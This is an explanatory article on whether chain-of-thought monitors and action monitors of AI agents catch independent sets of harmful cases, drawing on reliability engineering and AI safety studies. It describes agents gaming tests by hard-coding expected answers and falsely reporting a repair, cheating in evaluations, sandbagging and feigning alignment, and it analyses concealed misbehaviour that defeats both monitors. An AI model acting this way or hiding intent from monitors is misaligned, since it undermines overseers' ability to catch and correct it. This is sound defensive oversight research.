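# Do chain-of-thought monitoring and action monitoring give independent evidence?

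## What does each monitor read, and what would make their evidence independent?

Chain-of-thought monitoring and action monitoring are two ways of overseeing an AI agent, a system built around a language model that carries out tasks with little human help. In both, a second model, the monitor, reads a record of the agent's work and estimates whether the agent has misbehaved. An action monitor reads the commands the agent ran, the files it changed, and the answer it handed over. A chain-of-thought monitor reads what the agent wrote while deciding what to do. It is now typical for one advanced AI system to monitor another through both kinds of text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government.

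Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor and an action monitor each miss one harmful case in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of one in a hundred, but this is valid only if the monitors supply independent evidence. If both miss exactly the same cases, the pair still misses one in ten, and the second monitor adds nothing. "Independent" can mean at least four different things here.

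### How an agent reasons and acts

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it commits to an answer or an action. This text is its chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. When the model works as an agent, it alternates between reasoning and tool calls, which are structured requests to the surrounding software, such as to open a file, run a command or fetch a web page. The software carries out each request and returns a tool result. The model reads the result, reasons further and makes another call, repeating this until it writes a final output for the user. The transcript is the whole record, from the task to the final output.

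Much of the interest in CoT monitoring comes from a difference in how training treats reasoning and actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by trial and reward, rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and does not directly supervise the text leading up to it. That text may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before doing so. The paper also argues that models must write out some of their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks, but it calls CoT monitoring an imperfect extra layer. Written reasoning can leave out much of what produced an action, and researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects what produced the action.

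### How a transcript becomes an alarm

The monitor is usually another language model, which is given the agent's task, instructions about what to look for, and some or all of the transcript. It returns a suspicion score or a label. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the AI testing organisation METR, the score is the monitor's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the run should be flagged. The monitors in *Telling FIBS* (2026) score individual steps from 0 to 100, so they can show which steps in a long run are suspicious. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which measures how readily coding agents exploit the tests that grade them, includes a detector that must answer either "cheating" or "legit". Instead of a numerical threshold, it has an instruction to choose "cheating" when unsure.

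When a monitor gives a numerical score, someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags (the miss rate is the remainder), and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. METR's researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs in which agents did ordinary, harmless tasks. For one pairing of monitor and agent, the threshold was 0.12, so the monitor could raise an alarm even when its score indicated that misbehaviour was quite unlikely.

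At a false alarm rate of five per cent, a company whose agents complete 10,000 harmless sessions a day would face 500 false alarms daily. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. Korbak and colleagues mention blocking the suspicious response, replacing it with a safer action or reviewing it in more depth. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described a monitor that read both tool use and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed a longer sequence, which starts with probes of the model's internal activity and goes through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before the human response.

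### Three monitors and one false repair

A monitor's scope is what it is shown. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the options as the agent's actions, its CoT, or both. A CoT-only monitor receives the task and the written reasoning, but not the actions. An action-only monitor receives the task, tool calls, tool results and outputs, but not the reasoning. A full-context monitor receives all of these.

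One example will serve for all three. A shop's program calculates the price of orders, and a test compares its answer for one particular order with the correct price. The test fails because the program returns 18.41 instead of 18.40. The program rounds incorrectly, which also affects thousands of other orders. An agent is told to repair the program but cannot find the fault. It adds a line that returns 18.40 for this one order, runs the tests, sees them all pass and reports that the program now works.

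*Truthgate* (2026) gave coding agents tests that they could not honestly pass, and every cheat that arose naturally was of this kind: a branch, an early return, or a rule altered to fit the failing check. In the shop example, the three monitors would see the following.

| Part of the transcript | CoT-only | Action-only | Full-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task: repair the program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
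| Reasoning: the fault is hard to find, so return the expected price for this order | Yes | No | Yes |
| The edit: one new line for one order | No | Yes | Yes |
| The test results: all pass | No | Yes | Yes |
| The final report: program repaired | No | Yes | Yes |

The CoT-only monitor sees a plain statement of intent but no proof that the agent acted on it. An agent that considered the trick and then decided against it might produce much the same reasoning. The action-only monitor sees the offending line but not the stated intent, so it must infer that no honest repair would contain that line.

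That is easy when the line mentions a single order. Suppose instead that the agent writes a general rule that rounds down all orders below 20 euros. The test passes again, and the program is still broken. But shops do have rules like that, so someone who reads only the code may well accept it. If the agent admits in its reasoning that nothing in the specification supports the rule, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch the problem. Detection then depends partly on the reasoning, and *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

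The evidence can also be entirely in the actions. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models often did not reason about the cheating in their CoT. A CoT-only monitor has nothing to flag in such a run. *Truthgate* reports a similar case. Claude Sonnet, one of the three models tested, cheated 47 times and never named its special case in the text visible during the run. A judge model given the record still caught all 55 cheats by the three models.

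Independence still matters with a full-context monitor, because it reads both texts but returns only one score. If it misunderstands the edit, there is no second score that could flag the problem, and reassuring reasoning may even make it pass an edit that it would have flagged if it had read the edit alone. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the action-only monitor as its main setting for a related reason: the CoT may be unavailable or unfaithful, and an action-only monitor doesn't rely on it.

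Overseers can also inspect sources other than reasoning and actions. AISI lists two, the messages that agents send each other and a model's activations, which are the internal computations that produce its text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) says that actions or activations might give overseers what they need, but that the company has so far relied on the CoT as well.

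### Four meanings of "independent"

In the weakest sense, two monitors are independent if they **read different text**. The CoT-only and action-only monitors do this by design, apart from the shared task description. This guarantees little, because the same agent wrote both texts and the same monitor model may be reading them. Separately written software has a similar problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people separately wrote programs to a common specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places.

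A second sense is that the **reasoning adds information once a reader knows the actions**. Whether it can do so depends on what the monitor is looking for, as the formal set-up in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) helps to show. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the final action or answer, and Y the property of interest, such as "this program contains a special case". In that set-up a judge determines Y from X and O alone. An ideal CoT monitor works by forecasting which outputs are likely to follow from the reasoning, and then judging those. It follows that

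I(Y; Z | X, O) = 0.

Someone who already has the prompt and the output, and can extract everything in them that bears on Y, learns nothing more about Y from the reasoning. The code contains the special case regardless of what the agent wrote beforehand.

There are two ways around this result. First, a monitor can look for a property that the actions do not settle. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes what steps a model took from why it gave an answer. A wrong answer on an exam is harmless in itself but worrying if the model was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). In the shop example, the code shows a bad rule but may not show whether the agent knew it was bad. Second, real monitors are not ideal readers. They overlook things in long transcripts and give odd behaviour the benefit of the doubt, so reading the reasoning may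 help them notice what they could in principle have worked out from the code. When METR had agents carry out a second task alongside the assigned one, the average catch rate against GPT-5 rose from 52% to 80% once monitors could also read its reasoning.

Such a rise is good evidence for independence in the second sense, but it leaves open the third, that the two monitors' **errors are uncorrelated**. This third sense is conditional independence, which means that among harmful cases, knowing one monitor's verdict doesn't help predict the other's, and the same holds among harmless cases. The two groups must be considered separately because any two decent monitors, being right most of the time, will tend to agree over a mixture of harmful and harmless runs. The multiplication depends on whether the CoT-only monitor is more likely than usual to miss a false repair when the action-only monitor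 has missed it.

The fourth sense is that **no single cause defeats both monitors**. This claim covers how the monitors could fail, including in untested circumstances, whereas a correlation describes how they did fail on a particular set of runs.

An invented set of 100 false repairs shows how the second can hold while the third and fourth fail.

| | CoT-only monitor flags | CoT-only monitor misses |
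|---|---|---|
| **Action-only monitor flags** | 85 | 5 |
| **Action-only monitor misses** | 5 | 5 |

Each monitor misses ten runs. The reasoning clearly adds information, because the CoT-only monitor catches five of the ten false repairs that the action-only monitor missed. But the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that both monitors fail to flag, is 5%, while multiplying their separate miss rates would give 1%. When the action-only monitor misses a run, the CoT-only monitor also misses it half the time, rather than the one time in ten expected if their misses were independent.

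Now suppose that the five runs both monitors missed all happened the same way. The agent took the failing test as a sign that the shop rounds small orders down, sincerely said so in its reasoning, and wrote the rule into the program. Neither the agent nor the monitors had been given the shop's pricing policy, so both monitors found the rule plausible. Both failures came from the same missing document, so neither a better reader of code nor more candid reasoning would have prevented them.

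The numbers in the table are invented but plausible. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that inspect an agent's proposed actions before they run, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two judge models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, together they would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. A judge paired with fixed pattern-matching rules missed 1.3%, close to the roughly 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. These gates all read the text of the action and none of the agent's reasoning, so the figures can't be applied to a CoT-only monitor paired with an action-only monitor. They do show that multiplying miss rates can underestimate the joint rate by a factor of nearly five for one pair of safeguards and be about right for another.

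Even a pair that passes such a test might not be independent in the fourth sense. Yang found that in 50 of 112 batches, one judge's provider had served a different version of the model from the one requested. If two monitors had both been running on that model, the switch would have changed both at once, even if their errors had previously been unrelated.

Developers also use this reasoning outside monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes its safeguards as defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that if the failures of ten techniques are perfectly correlated, using all ten gives no more protection than using one. It also argues that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique to a more reliable one if the less reliable technique's failures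 overlap less with those of the others. On that view, adding a mediocre CoT-only monitor to an action-only monitor could be more useful than adding a second, excellent action-only monitor.

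## How much does a second monitor add if both tend to miss the same cases?

Whether a mediocre CoT-only monitor is worth more than a second, excellent action-only monitor depends on one quantity besides their miss rates, and a short derivation isolates it. Let x stand for one harmful case, such as a particular false repair to the shop's program. Write a(x) for the probability that the action-only monitor misses that case, and c(x) for the probability that the CoT-only monitor misses it. These are probabilities because a language model may score the same transcript differently on two readings. (If a monitor always returns the same verdict, its probability for each case is just 0 or 1, and the algebra is the same.)

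Suppose that, for any given case, the randomness left in one monitor's verdict has nothing to do with the randomness left in the other's. Both then miss case x with probability a(x) × c(x), and the joint miss rate is the average of this product over all harmful cases. But the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, and the difference is what statisticians call the covariance:

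cov(a, c) = mean(a × c) − mean(a) × mean(c).

Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = mean(a) × mean(c) + cov(a, c).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates, so the covariance is the whole error in assuming independence. It is positive when cases that are unusually hard for one monitor tend to be hard for the other too. The cases the first monitor misses are then disproportionately ones the second is bad at, so the second catches fewer of them than its overall record suggests. When the covariance is negative, the cases the first monitor misses tend to be ones the second handles well, and the pair does better than an independent pair would.

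The derivation assumed that the two monitors' verdicts are independent for each individual case, but their errors can still be correlated over harmful cases as a whole. This happens whenever the cases that are harder for one monitor also tend to be harder for the other.

If all one knows is the separate miss rates, they confine the joint rate to a range:

max(0, mean(a) + mean(c) − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(mean(a), mean(c)).

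The upper limit holds because every joint miss is also a miss by the better monitor. The lower limit matters only for bad monitors. For example, if two monitors miss 70% and 60% of cases, they must both miss at least 30%. If they miss 20% and 10%, they could both miss anywhere from zero to 10%. The two judge models that Yang tested both missed the same 5.2% of cases, about half of their upper limit of 10.5%.

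### A few cases that defeat both monitors

Of the last two monitors, the action-only monitor misses 20% of harmful cases and the CoT-only monitor misses 10%. If their misses were independent, 2% of harmful cases would get past both. Suppose instead that 5% of harmful cases are concealed, meaning that the actions look like ordinary work and the reasoning gives no sign of the intent, and that each monitor misses 90% of these. For the overall miss rates to stay the same, the action-only monitor must miss about 16.3% of the remaining cases and the CoT-only monitor about 5.8%. If their misses are independent within each group, the expected numbers for 10,000 harmful cases are as follows.

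| | Concealed | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Action-only monitor misses | 450 | 1,550 | 2,000 |
| CoT-only monitor misses | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Both miss | 405 | 89.7 | 494.7 |

The joint miss rate is about 4.9%, roughly two and a half times the predicted rate. Concealed cases make up 5% of harmful cases but about 82% of those both monitors miss.

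The second monitor is still well worth having. Of the 2,000 cases that the action-only monitor missed, the CoT-only monitor catches about 1,500, or three quarters, compared with the nine tenths it would catch if their misses were independent. The shared misses matter more for deciding where to direct further effort. Suppose the developers halve both monitors' misses on the other cases and leave the concealed ones alone. The miss rate falls to 12.25% for the action-only monitor and 7.25% for the CoT-only monitor. The product of the two rates falls from 2% to 0.9%, but the true joint miss rate falls only from 4.9% to 4.3%. Suppose instead that they improve only the CoT-only monitor, and only on concealed cases, so that it misses 50% of them rather than 90%. Its overall miss rate falls only from 10% to 8%, but the joint rate drops to 3.1%. A team that tracked only the separate miss rates would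 choose the first project, even though the second prevents more joint misses.

### Weak spots that fall in different places

Covariance can also help. A false repair is overt if it singles out one order and subtle if it looks like a plausible general rule. An overt repair stands out in the code but may leave no trace in the reasoning, while an agent may well have to work out a subtle one in its written reasoning. Suppose harmful cases are split equally between the two kinds and the monitors have these miss rates, again with independence within each group.

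| | Action-only misses | CoT-only misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt half | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Subtle half | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| All harmful cases | 32.5% | 30% | 7% |

Multiplying the two monitors' overall miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 9.75%. The actual joint rate is 7%, a covariance of −2.75 percentage points. Neither monitor performs well alone, but the joint rate is lower because each does best on the cases where the other does worst.

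If we replace the CoT-only monitor with a stronger action-only monitor that misses only 2% of overt cases and 30% of subtle ones, the replacement's overall miss rate is 16%, little more than half that of the CoT-only monitor. Yet the new pair misses about 9% of harmful cases, because both monitors often miss subtle ones. If the replacement instead had the same miss rates as the first action-only monitor on both overt and subtle cases, the joint miss rate would be 18%. A less reliable safeguard can therefore be the better addition if it tends to miss different cases. But a CoT-only monitor that missed 90% of overt cases and 60% of subtle ones would leave a joint miss rate of about 20%, worse than the 18% from two action-only monitors with matching miss rates.

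The 7% assumes that the two monitors' misses are independent inside each half, which is optimistic because subtle cases are not all equally subtle. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) treat the same problem for pairs of separately written programs in *Modelling software design diversity*. They split the covariance into a part due to differences between classes of cases and a part due to differences within them. They expect the second part to be positive in most practical settings, since cases of one kind tend to pose similar problems to everyone. If that is right, 7% is the lowest joint rate that an overseer could responsibly claim. If the misses overlapped as much as possible inside each half, the joint rate would be 12.5%, which is higher than it would be if the monitors were independent overall.

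### What silence from both monitors is worth

An overseer usually wants to know how likely it is that a run was harmful even though neither monitor raised an alarm. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it was harmful equal the odds before monitoring, multiplied by the probability of no alarm in a harmful run and divided by the probability of no alarm in a harmless one.

If each monitor in the earlier example with concealed cases has a 5% false-positive rate, and their false alarms are independent, 90.25% of harmless runs (0.95 × 0.95) trigger neither monitor.

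| Silent monitor | Harmful runs that pass | Harmless runs that pass | Odds of harm fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | 20% | 95% | 4.75 |
| CoT-only | 10% | 95% | 9.5 |
| Both, if misses were independent | 2% | 90.25% | 45 |
| Both, with concealed cases | 4.9% | 90.25% | 18 |

If one run in 100 is harmful to begin with, silence from both monitors brings this down to about one in 1,800. An overseer who assumed independence would believe it was about one in 4,500. Overlap among the false alarms hardly matters to this calculation: whether they coincide as much or as little as possible, the factor stays between 18 and 19. (It matters a good deal to the people who have to review the alarms, because a pair in which either monitor can raise one will flag somewhere between 5% and 10% of harmless runs.)

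The factor of 18 is an average over two kinds of harm, concealed and ordinary. In 81% of runs with concealed harm, neither monitor flags anything, so the absence of flags reduces the odds of concealed harm by a factor of only 1.1. The same happens in fewer than 1% of the other harmful runs, so the odds of ordinary harm fall by a factor of about 96. An overseer who worries mainly about concealment therefore learns almost nothing when neither monitor flags a run, even if the pair performs well overall.

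### How engineers met the same problem

Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago. A reactor may have several pumps so that one can fail safely, but a flood or a bad maintenance procedure can disable all of them. Fleming modelled the problem in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). Engineers now call these events common-cause failures, which the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The IAEA added that most of the recent safety assessments of nuclear plants had found that these failures contributed significantly to the frequency of core damage.

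The beta-factor model is the simplest tool for estimating how often components fail together. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes assigning a share β of a component's failure rate to common causes and the rest to random failure. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states the simplifying assumption that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. The model also neglects coincidences between random failures, so if each component fails with probability Q, the whole group fails with probability of roughly βQ. If Q is one in 1,000 and β is 0.1, two independent components would fail together one time in a million, while the beta-factor model gives one in 10,000. Adding more components of the same kind would not lower the model's estimate.

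For the invented table of 100 false repairs, in which each monitor missed ten and both missed five, β would be about a half. The model fits the concealment example less well, because concealment there defeats each monitor 90% of the time rather than always. It is still useful because it makes analysts ask what the components have in common. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* distinguishes the root cause from the coupling mechanism, which is how that cause reaches several components. In the shop, the root cause was the missing pricing policy, and the coupling mechanism was the incomplete task description that both monitors used. The IAEA normally treats fully diverse components as safe from common causes, but it warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. That warning seems to apply to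 two monitors that read different text but run on the same language model.

The problem is harder in software, because copies of a program contain identical mistakes. In the late 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. This relied on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

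Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a program that had already been through several million.

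Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from Virginia and Irvine often failed on the same inputs, so the overlap wasn't just a result of students at the same university making the same mistakes.

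About half of the faults involved more than one program, but programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same tests. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but there were only eight tests on which it made more than one of them fail. Another mistake, about when three points lie on a straight line, caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. Two safeguards that share a weakness may therefore fail together often or only rarely.

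Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the result, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their own conclusions were modest. They had tested one application, and their finding did not mean that multiple versions were useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that when the researchers combined the programs into groups of three with a majority vote, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as the single programs. Some groups were still less reliable than some single programs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the question has become topical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce.

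### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Knight and Leveson had asked the programmers which parts of the task they found hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already turned this intuition into mathematics. Let θ(x) be the share of all potential programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random, who never communicate, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this gives

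joint failure rate = mean(θ)² + variance(θ).

This is the covariance formula for the special case where each input is equally difficult for both members of the pair. The covariance is then a variance, which cannot be negative, so on average such pairs never do better than independent ones, and they do as well only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two similar coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

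A gap of one percentage point or less can still be a large relative error when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs, as one would hope a good safeguard's failures are. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example in which 99% of inputs never cause trouble and the remaining 1% vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, a pair of programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, more than 100 times as high. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar case for majority voting, with an average failure rate of two in 10,000. Bringing the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but 17 with a plausible spread of difficulty.

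They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote worse if more than half of programmers go wrong on certain inputs. That result doesn't apply to a pair of monitors when either can raise the alarm alone, because the second can't outvote the first. It would matter if an overseer required several monitors to agree before acting.

Diverse safeguards can still help because they need not find the same cases difficult. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) considers programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The covariance between these functions replaces the variance of a single shared one. Because covariance can be negative, two programs could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Monitors that read different text are an attempt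 to get the same benefit. The hope is that reasoning is revealing exactly where actions are ambiguous, which would make the covariance small or negative.

That hope needs evidence. Littlewood and colleagues report one data set with negative correlation, but it came from a somewhat contrived experiment with planted errors, and they saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They are also wary of a common argument for giving two safety systems different inputs, such as speed readings from aircraft instruments that work on different physical principles. Different sensors protect against the failure of one sensor, but they don't guarantee that the software interpreting the readings will avoid similar mistakes. Similarly, the chain of thought and the actions could both contain the clue, and both monitors could misjudge it.

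So somebody has to measure the dependence, which is difficult where the stakes are highest. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to have 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Acceptable failure rates for life-critical software are far lower, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence there.

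### Shared failures among AI safety techniques

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai apply this reasoning to AI. They assume that no known technique is reliable enough by itself to prevent a catastrophe, so safety requires combining several imperfect ones. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided.

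The concealment example falls between these extremes. If ten monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases overall, including 90% of the 5% that are concealed, all ten miss a case about 1.7% of the time. That is much lower than the 10% for a single monitor, but more than 100 million times what it would be if their misses were independent.

To find out where AI safety lies on this scale, Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. For example, AI systems might learn early in training to feign good behaviour, or judging a piece of work might be about as hard as doing it. Three techniques that fit easily into current training practice share nearly all their weaknesses: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three reward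 or correct a model's outputs, so they depend on someone being able to judge those outputs.

The comparison also includes two techniques that complement each other. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In the paper's assessment, debate could expose a system that feigns good behaviour but is vulnerable to collusion between the debaters, while representation engineering is not vulnerable to collusion but might not expose such a system. Together they would cover every condition on the list except that a system might generalise from its safety training in dangerous ways, a weakness the paper assigns to six of its seven techniques.

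Dung and Mai draw on this comparison to urge caution as well as the use of diverse techniques. If the available techniques fail in the same cases, catastrophic risk is higher than you would expect from the number of safeguards, and developers should proceed more slowly.

The general argument is sound because it follows from the covariance formula. The table is much weaker evidence, and its authors call the analysis exploratory. It covers training and design methods, not monitoring, so it has no row for a CoT-only or an action-only monitor. Its entries are mostly yes or no, but a shared weakness can produce anything from a handful of joint failures to complete overlap, as the 27 programs showed. Estimating the joint failure rate also requires knowing how often the condition occurs and how badly it affects each safeguard.

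The paper's approach captures something that averages over cases hide, because its failure conditions are mostly facts about a whole AI system, such as whether it is feigning good behaviour, rather than about a single run. Suppose a company's model either conceals its misbehaviour in every harmful run or never does, and the 5% in the concealment example is the probability that it always does. The expected joint miss rate is still 4.9%, but the company has only one model, and the rate for that model is either 0.9% or 81%. If the company measures its monitors on an earlier model that concealed nothing, it will find a joint miss rate of 0.9% and errors that look perfectly independent.

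## Why would written reasoning reveal what actions do not, and when does it fail to?

A CoT-only monitor is useful to the extent that it catches harmful runs that an action-only monitor misses. If the agent's reasoning in those runs is as innocuous as its actions, a better monitor won't help. There are good reasons to expect the reasoning to reveal more, including one that comes from how language models are built. But things a model never mentions in its reasoning can also influence its answer, even when the model needed to reason to reach it.

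### Intent, plans and motives

Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills sends 300 euros to an account it has never paid before. This could be an ordinary payment or the result of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions on a web page for an AI agent to follow. An action-only monitor would have to spot the planted instructions among everything else on the page. Korbak and colleagues give an example of reasoning that would reveal the attack: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

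A monitor that reads the reasoning during the run can also raise the alarm before the model acts. Some plans never lead to an action, but the CoT can still reveal them. Models that pretend to have the goals their developers want often reveal the pretence in their CoT, which can warn developers before the model has done anything wrong. The CoT may also show that a model has recognised that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

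Reasoning can also show the motive behind an output, which separates sandbagging from ignorance. Motive can be unclear in cheating too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, under rules about what they could attack. AISI counts any step outside the rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. The step alone doesn't show whether the model misread the rules. In some runs the reasoning did, because the model considered whether the step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

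### How much is left to learn once the actions are known

Let H be whether a run is harmful, A everything that the action-only monitor sees, and C the chain of thought. What the reasoning is worth to someone who has already read the actions is the conditional mutual information

I(H; C | A) = U(H | A) − U(H | A, C),

where U is the average uncertainty that remains about H, measured in bits. (Statisticians call U the entropy and usually write it as H, but that letter is taken.) The quantity is zero if the reasoning never changes a perfect reader's estimate of the chance of harm.

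For example, suppose that, judging by actions alone, a certain kind of run has a one in ten chance of being harmful, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If agents admit the harm in their reasoning in 90% of harmful runs, and never write anything similar in harmless ones, reading the reasoning removes 0.39 bits. If they admit it in only half of harmful runs, reading the reasoning removes 0.19 bits.

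In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and colleagues assume that the prompt and output determine whatever the monitor is looking for, which makes this quantity zero. They acknowledge in their conclusion that this assumption may not cover monitors that look for properties of the reasoning process or of the AI system itself.

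Under that assumption, they prove how much a CoT-only monitor can lose by not seeing the actions. For ideal readers of each kind of text,

0 ≤ accuracy from actions − accuracy from reasoning ≤ √(2 × I(H; A | C)).

The term under the root is the one defined above with reasoning and actions swapped. It measures how much someone who had read the reasoning would still learn from the actions. The lower limit means that an ideal reader of the actions never does worse than an ideal reader of the reasoning. The upper limit means that the gap is small if the reasoning already settles whatever matters about the action. The gap can be large only if the reasoning is compatible with several actions, some harmful and some not. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning describes a correct algorithm, but the question is whether the program will run out of memory and crash, which depends on a detail that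 the agent settles only when it writes the code.

The limit is loose. If the actions contain just 0.02 nats of information that the reasoning lacks (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gap could be as large as 20 percentage points.

Anwar and colleagues attribute the gap between a real CoT-only monitor and an ideal reader to two kinds of error, one in forecasting what the agent will do and one in judging it. The **information gap** measures how far the monitor's forecasts are from the agent's actual behaviour, and is large when the monitor can't understand the reasoning. The **elicitation error** measures how far the monitor's verdicts would be from the correct ones if it knew what the agent was going to do. If ε is the sum of the two errors, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal.

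They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability to reason in text that others can't follow. If models became better at this, the best monitor might be a copy of the agent. Its forecasts would match the agent's behaviour, so its information gap would be zero.

Elicitation error weakens the case that the two monitors are independent, because an action-only monitor also has to judge whether an output is harmful and can make the same mistake.

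However, the theorem that ranks actions above reasoning applies only to ideal readers, and a real CoT-only monitor can beat a real action-only one. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the plain text, but most people can read only the plain text. Similarly, one sentence in the reasoning, such as "this makes the check always pass", can explain a long change to a program. Anwar and colleagues treat this as a difference in usable information, which depends on the reader's abilities as well as on the text.

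### Why a transformer has to think in text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why an agent would write down reasoning that is useful to a monitor: it tends to think out loud, and on hard tasks it needs to. The need comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models.

A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers, and one trip up the stack is called a forward pass.

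1. Within a forward pass, information only moves upwards. Each layer works on what the layer below it has produced.
2. A layer can also draw on earlier tokens, but only on results from lower down the stack. Looking back gives it more material without making the stack any taller.
3. At the top, the model chooses a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack for the next forward pass. This is the only way for information to get from the top back to the bottom.
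4. A model with 60 layers that writes nothing down therefore has only 60 layers in which to carry out steps that each depend on the one before. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the longest chain of such steps can go up the stack about 1,000 times.
5. If a task needs a longer chain than one trip allows, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back.

(An agent's tool calls are text as well, and they re-enter the stack in the same way. Some of the working could therefore be in the actions, where an action-only monitor would see it.)

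Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its CoT as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes. They call this the externalised reasoning property. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but the readability of the CoT is an observation about current models. Models learn language from human writing and mostly keep to it when they reason, though nothing prevents them from using ordinary words with private meanings. Newer designs that can reason at length in their internal states, without turning each step into words, would not need the CoT as working memory.

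Models' tendency to think out loud on easier tasks, where they don't need to, is less reliable, because training or an awareness of being watched could remove it. It is unclear how much of CoT monitoring's success so far has depended on this tendency rather than on models needing to reason in writing. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Sabotage that involves planning ahead and avoiding detection probably does, but an agent with wide permissions might do great damage with one simple command.

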